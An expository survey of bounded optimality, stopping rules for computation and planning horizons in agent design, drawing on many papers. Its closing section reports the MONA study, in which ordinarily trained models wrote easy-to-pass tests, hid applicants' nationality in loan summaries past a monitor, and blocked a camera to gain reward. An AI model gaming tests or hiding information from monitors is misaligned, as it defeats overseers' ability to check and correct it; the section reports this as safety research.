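Let $M$ be a machine and $\mathcal{L}_M$ the finite set of programs it can run. Let $\mathbf{E}$ be a set of environments, each with a probability that the designer assigns to it. $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the average utility that results when program $l$ runs on $M$ in these environments. A bounded-optimal agent has the program

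$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

where argmax picks out the program with the highest value. The definition of perfect rationality has the same form, but it maximises over every possible function from histories to actions and doesn't mention $M$.

Russell and Subramanian call an agent function *feasible* if some program on $M$ produces each action at the right moment. This is much stricter than computability, which only requires the right output eventually. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game isn't $l_{\text{opt}}$, because it loses on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most don't play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected score under tournament conditions.

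It helps to maximise over programs because designers choose a program, which then determines all the actions. A standard that requires the best action in every situation can be unattainable even if each action is easy to produce. For any single game position, a very fast program can play the best move by always printing it. But Russell and Subramanian claim that no program on a personal computer can play the best move in every position under tournament rules.

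Comparing programs also helps when the environment can predict the agent. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a choice between a certain reward of 0.5 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program would take the certain reward and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both payoffs before choosing would run into a contradiction, because whichever option it expected to take, the other would pay more. Comparing programs avoids this contradiction, since programs that take the certain reward get 0.5 and the others get 0. Oesterheld and colleagues warn, however, that the designer can face the same paradox, presumably when the environment predicts the designer's choice of program.

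### Sorting mail against an unknown deadline

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has to act before the next letter arrives, and arrival times are random. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1, a letter in the wrong bin is worth 0, and the machine can also reject a letter for a fixed value.

The agent's program is a sequence of neural networks for reading the same zip code. Each has a running time and an accuracy. The machine runs them in order, and when it receives the signal for the next letter, it uses the answer from the most accurate network that has finished. The designer must choose the networks and their order.

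If the deadline is known, the best program is just the most accurate network that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but every second costs $c$, the best program is the single network with the highest accuracy minus $c$ times its running time. A random deadline can make it worth running several networks. Suppose that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds, a missed deadline is worth 0, and there are three networks:

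- one with accuracy 0.2 that takes 2 seconds;
- one with accuracy 0.5 that takes 5 seconds;
- one with accuracy 0.7 that takes 7 seconds.

The most accurate network has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so running it alone scores $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. Running the 2-second network and then the 5-second one scores $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. No sequence scores higher. The 5-second network alone also scores 0.25, so a bounded-optimal program need not be unique. For larger problems, Russell and Subramanian give an algorithm that finds a best sequence in time proportional to $n^2 L$, where $n$ is the number of networks and $L$ is their total running time.

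They then simulated a sorter with 40 networks, whose running times ranged from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed an accuracy of $1 - e^{-0.9t}$ for a network that runs for $t$ seconds, which is 59% after one second and 93% after three. They compared the optimal sequence with the best single network and with two rules of thumb, which picked the network that would finish before the next letter in 50% or 90% of cases. The optimal sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. Unlike the single network, the sequence was largely unaffected by more variable arrival times.

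The result proves that an agent that could actually run is optimal, but only within a small class of programs, the possible arrangements of the 40 given networks. A different kind of program might do better on the same chip, such as one whose later networks reuse earlier networks' calculations. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) makes this restriction explicit by defining bounded optimality relative to a given class of programs.

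### The better program depends on the budget

The best program for one compute budget may be a poor choice for another. Suppose program A reaches a quality of 0.6 after one second and never improves, while program B is at 0.3 after one second and improves steadily to 0.9 after ten. If these are the only two programs, A is bounded-optimal for a one-second deadline and B for a ten-second deadline. B overtakes A at 5.5 seconds. Someone who tests both programs with ten seconds per decision will choose B, but if they then deploy it with one second per decision, they will get half the quality that A would have provided.

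Programs A and B can both be far from the unbounded optimum. They would still be the best available at their own deadlines even if a program that needs an hour could earn a reward of 50.

If the deadline is equally likely to be one second or ten, A and B both average 0.6. A program that runs A for a second, keeps its answer and then runs B does better. It scores 0.6 at one second and about 0.83 at ten, when B has run for nine seconds, so it averages about 0.72.

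### What a constant-factor speed-up concedes

Small changes in the deadline or the hardware can change which program is bounded-optimal, which makes general results hard to prove. Algorithm analysis avoids a similar problem by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian take the same approach in defining *asymptotic bounded optimality*.

They give each environment a complexity $n$, such as the number of cities in a route-planning problem. $V^*(l, M, n, \mathbf{E})$ is the lowest value that program $l$ obtains on machine $M$ in any environment in $\mathbf{E}$ of complexity $n$. The program is worst-case asymptotically bounded-optimal in $\mathbf{E}$ on $M$ if

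$$\exists k, n_0 \;\; \forall l', n: \quad n > n_0 \;\Rightarrow\; V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E}),$$

where $kM$ is a version of $M$ that is $k$ times as fast, or has $k$ times as much memory. In other words, once environments are complex enough, $l$ on the improved machine has a worst case at least as good as that of any program on the original machine. There is also an average-case version, which drops $n$ and requires

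$$\exists k \;\; \forall l': \quad V(l, kM, \mathbf{E}) \ge V(l', M, \mathbf{E}).$$

The worst-case definition requires one value of $k$ to work at every level of complexity above $n_0$. If a program's running time grows exponentially and a competitor's grows only linearly, the slower program will usually fail this test, because it needs an ever larger speed-up to keep pace.

Both versions give up any guarantee about how well $l$ performs on the machine we have. With a one-second deadline, program B satisfies the average-case definition with $k = 5.5$, because a machine 5.5 times as fast would raise its score to 0.6 within the second, but on the original machine it still scores 0.3. Even the chess program that is $10^{50}$ times too slow would qualify with $k = 10^{50}$. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such a program "unless $k$ were enormous", so a claim of asymptotic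 bounded optimality needs to state $k$.

They speed up the machine instead of giving the program more time because these programs decide for themselves how long to run and the environment keeps changing while they run.

### Programs that don't need to know the deadline

The speed-up makes it possible to build a *universal* program, which is asymptotically bounded-optimal for every pattern of deadlines in a family. The program runs a series of programs designed for known deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. (The starting unit has to be shorter than the running time of any program in the series.)

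Suppose the interruption comes after $t$ seconds. The first deadline that is at least $t$ is less than $2t$. Since the deadlines double, running every program up to and including the one for that deadline takes less than twice that deadline, and so less than $4t$ in total. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes them all within $t$ seconds, and its answer is at least as good as that of a program designed for a deadline of exactly $t$. With the three networks above, the universal program does nothing for the 1-second deadline, runs the 2-second network for the 2-second deadline and again for the 4-second one, and then runs the 7-second network for the 8-second deadline. The second run of the 2-second network is wasted, but the fourfold speedup already allows for it.

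If the programs in the series are themselves only asymptotically bounded-optimal, the total factor is four times the largest of their own factors.

The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal announces the deadline, it can stop then. If there is only a penalty for each second, someone has to supply a target quality, since the right stopping time depends on the penalty. Russell and Subramanian tested a universal program in the mail sorter, on a machine four times as fast as the original. It had higher throughput and accuracy than the sequence designed for each arrival rate, but those sequences ran on the original machine, so the universal program isn't necessarily better on equal hardware.

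### When to stop computing

The mail sorter's sequence is an anytime algorithm, since we can stop it at any moment and still get an answer. If an anytime algorithm keeps its best answer so far, more time never makes the answer worse. However, an answer is usually less useful the longer we wait for it.

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* illustrates this trade-off in its section on computational limits with an example in which the quality of the answer rises in jumps while the penalty for waiting grows steadily. The agent gets the best result by acting after about 2.5 units of time. If it takes more than 4.3 units, the result is worse than if it had acted on its first guess.

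The value of computation is the expected improvement in the answer minus the cost of the time it takes. If $Q(t)$ is the quality after $t$ seconds and each second costs $c$, the value of computing for another $\Delta$ seconds is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q(t+\Delta)] - Q(t) - c\,\Delta.$$

The simplest rule is to stop computing when the expected improvement from another second is smaller than the loss from the delay. This works well when improvements get steadily smaller, but it can fail when quality jumps. Suppose an algorithm's solution quality stays at 0.3 for nine seconds and jumps to 0.9 at the tenth, and each second of delay reduces utility by 0.03. The next second brings no improvement, so an agent following the rule stops immediately, even though ten seconds of computation would add 0.6 and lose 0.3 to delay. A safer rule is to stop only when no amount of further computation is expected to add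 more than the delay would lose.

A perfect stopping rule doesn't guarantee that an agent is running the best program. Suppose each second of computation reduces utility by 0.05. Program B gains about 0.067 per second before this reduction, so it is worth running for the full ten seconds, which gives $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$. Program A gives $0.6 - 0.05 = 0.55$ after one second. An agent that runs B and makes every stopping decision correctly therefore still does worse than one that runs A. B is the better program only if the reduction per second is less than about 0.033.

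People seem to take the value of computation into account when deciding how long to think. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* used a chess engine and a large set of online games to test whether players think longer when thinking is more useful. Their move times reflected both the benefit of further thought and the disadvantage of using up time, and the strength of the link with the benefit was related to expertise.

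### The regress, and how bounded optimality ends it

Estimating the value of computation is itself a computation, known as metareasoning. To use its time optimally, an agent would have to decide whether this estimate is worth making, then whether that decision is worth making, and so on. Type II rationality avoids this regress only by assuming that choosing how to deliberate takes no computation.

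Estimating the expected gain is also a problem, because the agent needs probabilities for the results of computations it hasn't finished. Standard probability theory gives logically equivalent statements the same probability, so an agent that followed it would already know the result of every calculation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that estimates made in limited time cannot satisfy the standard axioms. Good called such estimates dynamic probabilities. Many attempts to formalise bounded rationality still have the agent use ordinary probabilities for unfinished computations.

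Bounded optimality ends the regress within the agent by scoring the program as a whole. The program may include metareasoning, but no part of it has to be optimal on its own. A crude rule such as "always think for three seconds" can be part of the best program if every cleverer rule uses more time than it saves.

Whether cleverer rules improve performance enough to justify the computation they use is an empirical question. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, predicts that an agent that continually reallocates computation between observing, acting and deliberating will outperform one with a fixed schedule and the same total budget. He says that finding no improvement over a well-tuned fixed schedule would count against this prediction. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't yet report results.

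### Who knows the environment?

The definition of bounded optimality requires a set of environments and their probabilities. For the mail sorter, the designer has to know each network's accuracy and running time, as well as the distribution of arrival times.

Some of this can be learned from experience. Russell and Subramanian prove that if each learned network is within $\epsilon$ of the best network with the same running time, and each accuracy estimate is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth, the resulting program is within $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$ of the optimum. With errors of 0.02 and 0.01, for example, the program is within 0.04 of the optimum. But the theorem takes the running times and arrival distribution as given and assumes that future letters resemble the training examples.

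Kumar and colleagues explicitly interpret the environment's probabilities as the designer's uncertainty, and add that in real applications we typically can't write these probabilities down. This is reasonable, but it limits what the optimality claim establishes. If the designer is wrong about the environment, a program can be bounded-optimal under the designer's beliefs and still perform badly in use, just as the two-toss policy was optimal on average but not for a particular pair of coins.

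### Finding the best program can be harder than the task

Nobody can test $2^{2^{26}}$ chess programs, so the definition doesn't give us a practical way to find the best one. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell us how best to use, for example, ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem.

Researchers have had a similar debate about the human mind. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose explaining human thinking as the best use of limited time and cognitive resources, an idea they base on bounded optimality. Critics reply that accounting for the time and resources computation uses makes an optimisation problem harder to solve. One answer is that people rely on heuristics, simple rules that usually work well, and use another heuristic to choose among them. This leaves open how the mind came to have such good heuristics.

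A common explanation for resource-rational designs is that evolution produced them. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) proves that this only moves the difficulty from the agent to evolution. In its formal model, finding a resource-rational design is intractable, meaning roughly that no method can solve every case without using astronomical resources on large ones. By contrast, evolution in this model could tractably produce a classically rational agent, but that agent would then face intractable decisions.

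Their proofs concern evolution, but a human designer searching for the best program seems to face the same kind of problem. This doesn't rule out bounded optimality, for two reasons. An intractable problem can have easy special cases, such as the mail sorter. The designer also has to search only once, on a larger computer if necessary, while the agent may use the result millions of times.

We can also use the definition without finding the optimum. Kumar and colleagues propose maximising average reward subject to a limit on computation per time step. They expect an exact solution to be intractable even in simple environments, but they still consider the objective useful for comparing designs. If two agents have the same budget, the one that collects more reward is better, even if we don't know how far either is from the optimum.

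Oesterheld and colleagues instead require good performance only in the long run. Their agent faces a sequence of decisions and considers a set of hypotheses, each of which specifies a recommended option and a promised reward.

1. Each hypothesis has an account, and its bid cannot exceed its balance.
2. The highest bidder determines the agent's action.
3. That hypothesis pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward.
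4. Every hypothesis also gets small allowances over time, so that one with a poor record can eventually bid again.

A hypothesis that promises too much loses money and influence. Where AIXItl relies on proofs, this agent checks promises against results.

For example, suppose one option pays the value of a distant binary digit of $\pi$, either 0 or 1, and the other pays a stated amount $x$. Calculating the digit would take too long. If no method within the agent's compute budget predicts such digits better than chance, the agent learns to bet on the digit when $x$ is below 0.5 and to take $x$ when it is above.

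The agent also needs much less computation than AIXItl relative to its competitors. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it generally can't stay within the time limit of the hypotheses it covers, but the factor by which it exceeds the limit can grow as slowly as we like. In exchange, we give up guarantees about any finite set of decisions. The agent considers only the reward from the current decision, so the theory doesn't cover planning.

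### Can a suitable limit excuse any behaviour?

We can make almost any behaviour bounded-optimal by choosing the machine to fit it. Suppose an agent in the coin game tosses coin 1 a hundred times, regardless of the results. On a machine that can't read or store the results, every program averages 50 heads, so this one is as good as any other. If the machine can run only one program, that program is automatically optimal.

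Lieder and Griffiths make a related complaint about psychology, where researchers have often used "bounded rationality" without specifying the limits or how they constrain performance. Infinitely many mechanisms are consistent with such a vague claim. They propose specifying the limits precisely and treating them as fixed when deriving the best mechanism.

The same problem arises when we try to work out an agent's goals from its behaviour. As *Modeling needs user modeling* explains, we can't infer which reward an agent is maximising unless we know how it does the maximising. The agent that always tosses coin 1 may want heads but be unable to remember results, or it may have a perfect memory and prefer coin 1.

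This objection is much less serious if we measure the limits independently of the behaviour they are supposed to explain. That is difficult for people, but we can usually measure a computer's speed and memory before we run the agent. The environment and utility function must also be fixed before the run, because a designer who can adjust them afterwards can make any program look optimal.

### Agents smaller than their environment

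Unlike the mail sorter, whose program is fixed once the designer has chosen it, a learning agent changes as it runs. Russell and Subramanian note that an agent too small for its environment may never settle on a stable program and may have to keep rewriting itself as its current version becomes obsolete.

Kumar and colleagues develop this idea with a variation on the coin game in which each coin may be replaced by a new one before every toss. If the probability of replacement is 0.1, a coin lasts ten tosses on average, so most old results come from coins no longer in play. An exact calculation has to consider every time each coin might last have been replaced, and the number of possibilities grows with the history. An agent with a fixed amount of computation per toss could instead use a running average that gives more weight to recent results, since old ones are of little use in this game.

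The usual measure of learning is *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the relevant facts from the beginning. In many standard problems, regret per step shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. Kumar and colleagues argue that this typically doesn't happen when an agent with limited computation faces a complex environment. In the game with replaced coins, even unlimited computation wouldn't eliminate regret, since no agent can know a new coin's bias before tossing it. Regret therefore combines losses from missing information with losses from limited computation. Comparing the agent with the best program on the same machine is fairer, although we rarely know what that program would achieve.

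Recent work still puts resource limits into the objective itself. Wen, Precup and colleagues did so for memory in 2025, and Csaky subtracts separate penalties for observation, action, computation and memory from the agent's reward. He also lets the agent change its own capacities, for example by increasing its available computation. Russell and Subramanian's definition holds the machine $M$ fixed. If an agent can rent more processors, anyone who claims it is optimal has to say whether those processors count as part of $M$ or as something the agent obtains from its environment. The distinction matters because a program that is best on one computer may do worse than a program that starts by renting a thousand more.

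## Planning horizon: how far ahead the agent counts reward

The expectimax formula requires a planning horizon $m$ to produce an action. The rules of the coin game set $m$, but AIXI's definition does not specify it. Changing the horizon can reverse an agent's choice even if its model, rewards and computer stay the same.

### Finite, receding and discounted horizons

A finite horizon ends at a fixed time. An agent with a lifetime of 100 steps counts 100 rewards at the start, 99 after its first action and one before its last. A receding horizon has a fixed length. The agent might count the next 10 rewards, take one action and then plan again for the 10 rewards after that. A discounted horizon never ends, but the discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards.

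The effective horizon of a discounted agent is usually given as $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. This is also the discounted sum of a reward of 1 at every step forever. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ they carry about 35% of the total weight. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps after which only a small share $\varepsilon$ of the weight remains. This is $\log \varepsilon / \log \gamma$, rounded up. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it gives the 44 steps of AIXI's lookup table.

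Hutter objects that any discount factor introduces an arbitrary time scale. As one alternative, he considers multiplying the reward at step $k$ of the agent's life by $k^{-\alpha}$, which makes the horizon grow with age. With $\alpha = 2$, an agent at step 100 values a reward at step 141 half as much as an immediate reward, and at step 1,000 the same is true of a reward at step 1,414. He compares this to people, who at age $k$ usually don't plan for much more than the next $k$ years.

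### A choice that depends on the horizon

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, which ends the task, or keep walking, which earns nothing for four steps and 10 on the fifth. If its horizon is four steps or fewer, it doesn't count the 10, so it takes the 1. If its horizon is five steps or more, it walks.

Under discounting, the later reward is worth $10\gamma^4$, so the agent walks if $\gamma$ is above $0.1^{1/4}$, or about 0.56. The effective horizon at that threshold is only 2.3 steps, even though the reward is five steps away, because a large reward can outweigh heavy discounting. If the later reward were 1.5 instead of 10, the agent would walk only if $\gamma$ were above 0.90, an effective horizon of more than 10 steps. We therefore can't tell from the effective horizon alone whether a reward five steps away will affect the agent's choice.

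### Part of the goal, or a limit on planning?

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two horizons. The evaluation horizon is part of the problem and determines how we score a policy. The planning horizon is a setting of the planning algorithm. Shortening only the planning horizon changes how well the agent pursues its goal, whereas shortening the evaluation horizon changes the goal itself.

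Two hypothetical robots face the choice above. One has a battery that lasts four steps, so it could never reach the 10, and taking the 1 is optimal. The other can run all day, but it plans only four steps ahead to save time. It also takes the 1 and gets 9 less than it could have, but we can't tell the robots apart by watching this choice.

We could tell the two robots apart by letting both planners look further ahead. The robot with the short battery would still take the 1, while the other robot would start walking. Faster hardware can therefore change an agent's behaviour without changing its goal, if the agent uses the extra speed to plan further ahead. Both robots choose optimally for a four-step task, but only the one with the short battery has such a task, so someone who calls either robot optimal should state both the task's horizon and the planner's.

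### How much a shorter horizon can cost

Suppose the goal is the discounted return over an endless future, each reward is between 0 and $r_{\max}$, and the agent plans as if everything ended after $H$ steps. The rewards it ignores are worth at most

$$\gamma^H r_{\max} + \gamma^{H+1} r_{\max} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^H r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The best plan for $H$ steps collects at least as much reward in those steps as any other plan. Another plan can only do better after step $H$, so the loss from planning only $H$ steps ahead is at most this truncation bound. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, the highest possible return is 100, and the bound falls below 1 at 459 steps. Every 69 further steps halve it. *Dual dynamic programming for stochastic programs over an infinite horizon* (2023) uses a similar formula to choose a planning horizon, which grows only with the logarithm of the required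 accuracy.

This bound applies to an agent that makes a plan once and follows it. An agent with a receding horizon replans at every step and could lose up to this amount at each decision. The discounted sum of these losses can be $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as large, so guaranteeing a total loss below 1 requires planning 917 steps ahead instead of 459.

Exhaustive planning falls far short of these horizons. Even with the 30-step expectimax search, which would take 36 years, the truncation error at $\gamma = 0.99$ could be as large as 74 out of a possible 100, so the guarantee is almost useless.

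The actual loss may be far smaller than the bound. If actions affect only the immediate reward, a horizon of 1 loses nothing. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari look for properties of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss when the model is accurate.

In some problems, planning over a finite horizon loses no reward. *How long is long enough?* (2024) studies when to charge and discharge energy storage as prices change. It calls a planning horizon a *forecast horizon* if the decisions for an initial period, such as the first 24 time steps, are also optimal for the infinite problem, whatever the prices after that horizon. Any longer planning horizon is a forecast horizon too. In the walking example, if no rewards follow the 10, the shortest forecast horizon for the first decision is 5.

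### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor between some threshold and 1. In the walking example, walking is Blackwell optimal with a threshold of about 0.56. Above that threshold, making the agent more patient doesn't change what it should do.

*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the classical theorem that every finite Markov decision process has a Blackwell-optimal policy. The discount factors from 0 up to 1 divide into a finite number of intervals, each with a policy that is optimal throughout. A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest average reward, but Blackwell optimality is the stricter criterion.

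*A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) points out that the threshold is generally unknown in reinforcement learning. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) shows that knowing a policy's threshold wouldn't always be enough to find a Blackwell-optimal policy, because another policy can tie with that policy at a higher discount factor. For example, suppose one policy earns 0.64, 0 and 1 in three steps and another earns 0, 1.6 and 0. The first is better at every discount factor except 0.8, where both are worth 1.28, so a planner that uses 0.8 may return either.

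*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to language models that reason before they answer. Discounting favours shorter reasoning when two policies succeed equally often, but if the discount factor is too low, it can also favour a shorter policy that succeeds less often. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time after 100 tokens and another succeeds 95% of the time after 200. If each token counts as a step, a discount factor of 0.999 favours the shorter policy, while 0.9999 favours the longer one. A Blackwell-optimal policy is the shortest among those with the highest success rate, though this claim still depends on the class of policies being compared.

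### Postponing forever

The classical theorem covers only finite Markov decision processes. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* describes a task outside this class, in which an agent receives nothing until it first chooses to act. If it first acts at step $k$, it receives a single reward of $(k-1)/k$, so waiting one more step always increases the reward slightly. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent should act at step 4, for a reward of 0.75. With 0.99 it should wait until about step 10, and with 0.9999 until about step 100. The best time to act keeps getting later as the discount factor approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell optimal.

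A receding horizon makes the agent wait forever. With a horizon of 5, the agent plans at step 1 to act at step 5, for a reward of 4/5. At step 2 its horizon extends to step 6, where acting gives a reward of 5/6, so it now plans to act then. At every step it plans to wait four steps and then act, so it never acts. An agent with a fixed lifetime of five steps would act at step 5.

This is an example of time inconsistency, in which an agent changes its plans without learning anything new. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes this to bad planning, since the agent incorrectly predicts its own future actions. As *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) recounts, the economist Robert Strotz showed that if an agent always applies the same weights to rewards one step away, two steps away and so on, only geometric discounting, with weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2,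 \dots$, keeps its plans consistent. The paper also uses game theory to analyse what an agent should do if it knows its discounting will change.

A fixed lifetime and Hutter's weight $k^{-\alpha}$ also avoid the inconsistency, because each reward's weight depends on when the reward arrives and not on when the agent makes its plan. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes this combination of consistent plans and a growing horizon as an effective way to discount.

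Removing the horizon can also make an agent postpone reward endlessly. In Hutter's example, an agent that works for $\sqrt{l}$ days in a row can then take $l$ days of holiday, and only holidays give reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would yield about 73 days of holiday. The longer the lifetime, the longer the agent should work first, and with an infinite lifetime it may work forever and receive no reward.

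### Exploration that pays off too late

Lever A always gives a reward of 0.6. Lever B has a 10% chance of being a good lever that always gives 1; otherwise it always gives 0. One pull reveals which. Trying B first loses an average of 0.5 on the first step, since its expected reward is 0.1, and gains an average of 0.04 on each remaining step. With a horizon of 13 steps, the expected total reward is 7.8 for sticking with A and 7.78 for trying B first. With 14 steps, the totals are 8.4 and 8.42.

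An agent with a receding horizon of 13 therefore never tries B, even if it runs for a million steps. If B is good, the agent loses 0.4 at every step. Its model of its own uncertainty is correct and each 13-step plan is optimal, so better planning or a faster computer would help only if the horizon also became longer. A discounting agent tries B if $\gamma$ is above about 0.926, an effective horizon of 13.5 steps. The effective horizon is a good guide here because the benefit of exploring is a steady stream of reward.

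An agent may also explore at first and then stop. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives an example with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent must explore early in its life, but if it explores at step 100 and gets no reward, the chance that further exploration will succeed is too small to justify the reward the agent would give up.

To overcome this, an agent has to explore more than its expected reward justifies. The agent in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* explores randomly in phases. A phase that begins at step $t$ lasts $\log t$ steps, so the phases eventually become longer than any fixed effective horizon. But even with base-2 logarithms, a phase of 44 steps can't begin until about step 18 trillion. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) instead makes its agent more likely to explore when it expects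 to learn more. The paper proves that this agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded, although Leike and Hutter's earlier review listed this property as unattainable. It is still unknown whether more farsighted agents can achieve it. As with BayesExp, exploring enough for such guarantees is dangerous, according to the 2020 paper.

A short horizon sometimes helps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that AIXI with a constant horizon of 1 succeeds at predicting sequences, because no threat of later punishment can affect its choice.

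### Why a learned model favours a shorter horizon

The truncation bound assumes that the agent's model is correct. Jiang and colleagues show that if an agent estimates its model from a small amount of data, a shorter planning horizon can produce a better policy, even when computation is unlimited.

They generated 1,000 random Markov decision processes with 10 states and two actions each. For each process, they created 1,000 datasets of each size (5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories), with 10 random actions per trajectory. They estimated a model from each dataset and calculated that model's optimal policy at planning discount factors from 0 to 0.99. Then they scored every policy in the true process with a discount factor of 0.99.

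The best discount factor for planning was usually well below the 0.99 used for scoring. Its average over all the processes rose with more data but stayed below about 0.65. That corresponds to an effective horizon of under three steps, compared with 100 steps for scoring.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting. If $\gamma = 0$, the best policy picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, whatever the transition probabilities are. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies can be optimal for some set of transition probabilities. With 10 states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them can be optimal once $\gamma$ is high enough. The more policies the planner can choose from, the more likely it is to pick one that looks good only because of chance patterns in the data.

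A long horizon also magnifies the effect of errors in the model. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 100, so an error of 0.1 in the probability of reaching it changes an action's estimated value by about 10. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the same error changes the estimate by only about 0.1.

Their theorem assumes that the agent knows the rewards and has $n$ samples for each state and action. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

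$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}},$$

where $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ is the discount factor used for scoring, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that can be optimal at $\gamma$. The left-hand term is the cost of planning with a shorter horizon than the goal requires, and it shrinks as $\gamma$ rises. The right-hand term is the cost of errors in the model. It grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data.

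The bound is too loose to be useful for choosing a horizon. With 10 states, two actions, 20 samples each, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it exceeds 170, although no policy can lose more than 100. Jiang and colleagues suggest cross-validation instead, which tests each discount factor on data withheld from the model. This came close to the best fixed discount factor for every amount of data tested.

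Short horizons probably work better in these random processes than in many real tasks. Each action leads at random to one of five states, so its influence likely fades within a few steps. In the walking example, a discount factor below 0.56 gives the wrong answer no matter how much data the agent has.

Jiang and colleagues found similar evidence with UCT, a widely used planner, when it had a correct model but could sample only a limited number of imagined futures. They tested it on a benchmark whose episodes last hundreds of steps. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 samples, UCT did best at an intermediate planning depth within the 20 steps tested, and this depth increased with the number of samples.

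*HaM-World* (2026) finds the same trade-off with a much more complex learned model. The agent plans a short sequence of actions and replans after every real observation. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long as at the default of 6. Performance was still above the default on one task but fell by 8.8% to 85.8% on the other three.

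### Limiting the horizon in training for safety

Designers can also shorten the horizon to make an agent safer. Agents often optimise a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what their designers want. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers wouldn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses hacks that need several steps, where an early action is useful only because it sets up a later one.

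Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent with a horizon of 1. In state $s$, it learns to choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. In the walking example, an overseer who knows about the 10 could give an approval of 10 for the first step, and an agent with a horizon of 1 would walk. But if an action is useful only for a hack that the overseer hasn't thought of, it earns no extra approval, so training gives the agent no reason to learn it.

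The limit applies to the training objective, not to the computation the agent may use after training. The trained agent can still show behavior that takes many steps.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, two of which used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

- **Coding.** The model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, which it had to get through its own tests. The reward for the tests covered their correctness but not their thoroughness. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. It earned more reward than with MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests.
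- **Loan applications.** The model summarised an application without mentioning nationality and then made a decision from the summary alone. In this artificial dataset, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and finances predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the summary, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. A monitor almost never noticed. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.
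- **Camera Dropbox.** An agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this happen. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. With a horizon of 1 it did the intended task, and with a long enough horizon it blocked the camera.

In the last environment, the researchers also added random errors to the overseer's approval. The agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even with large errors, some horizon still gave good performance without hacking. A fourth environment, an auction, was inconclusive because ordinary training didn't produce the expected collusion.

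MONA can reduce performance because the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which initially looked like a mistake to top Go players. In theory, MONA finds an optimal policy if the overseer's approval equals the value of continuing optimally, but no real overseer can supply such approval for a complex task. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because the risks were still limited.

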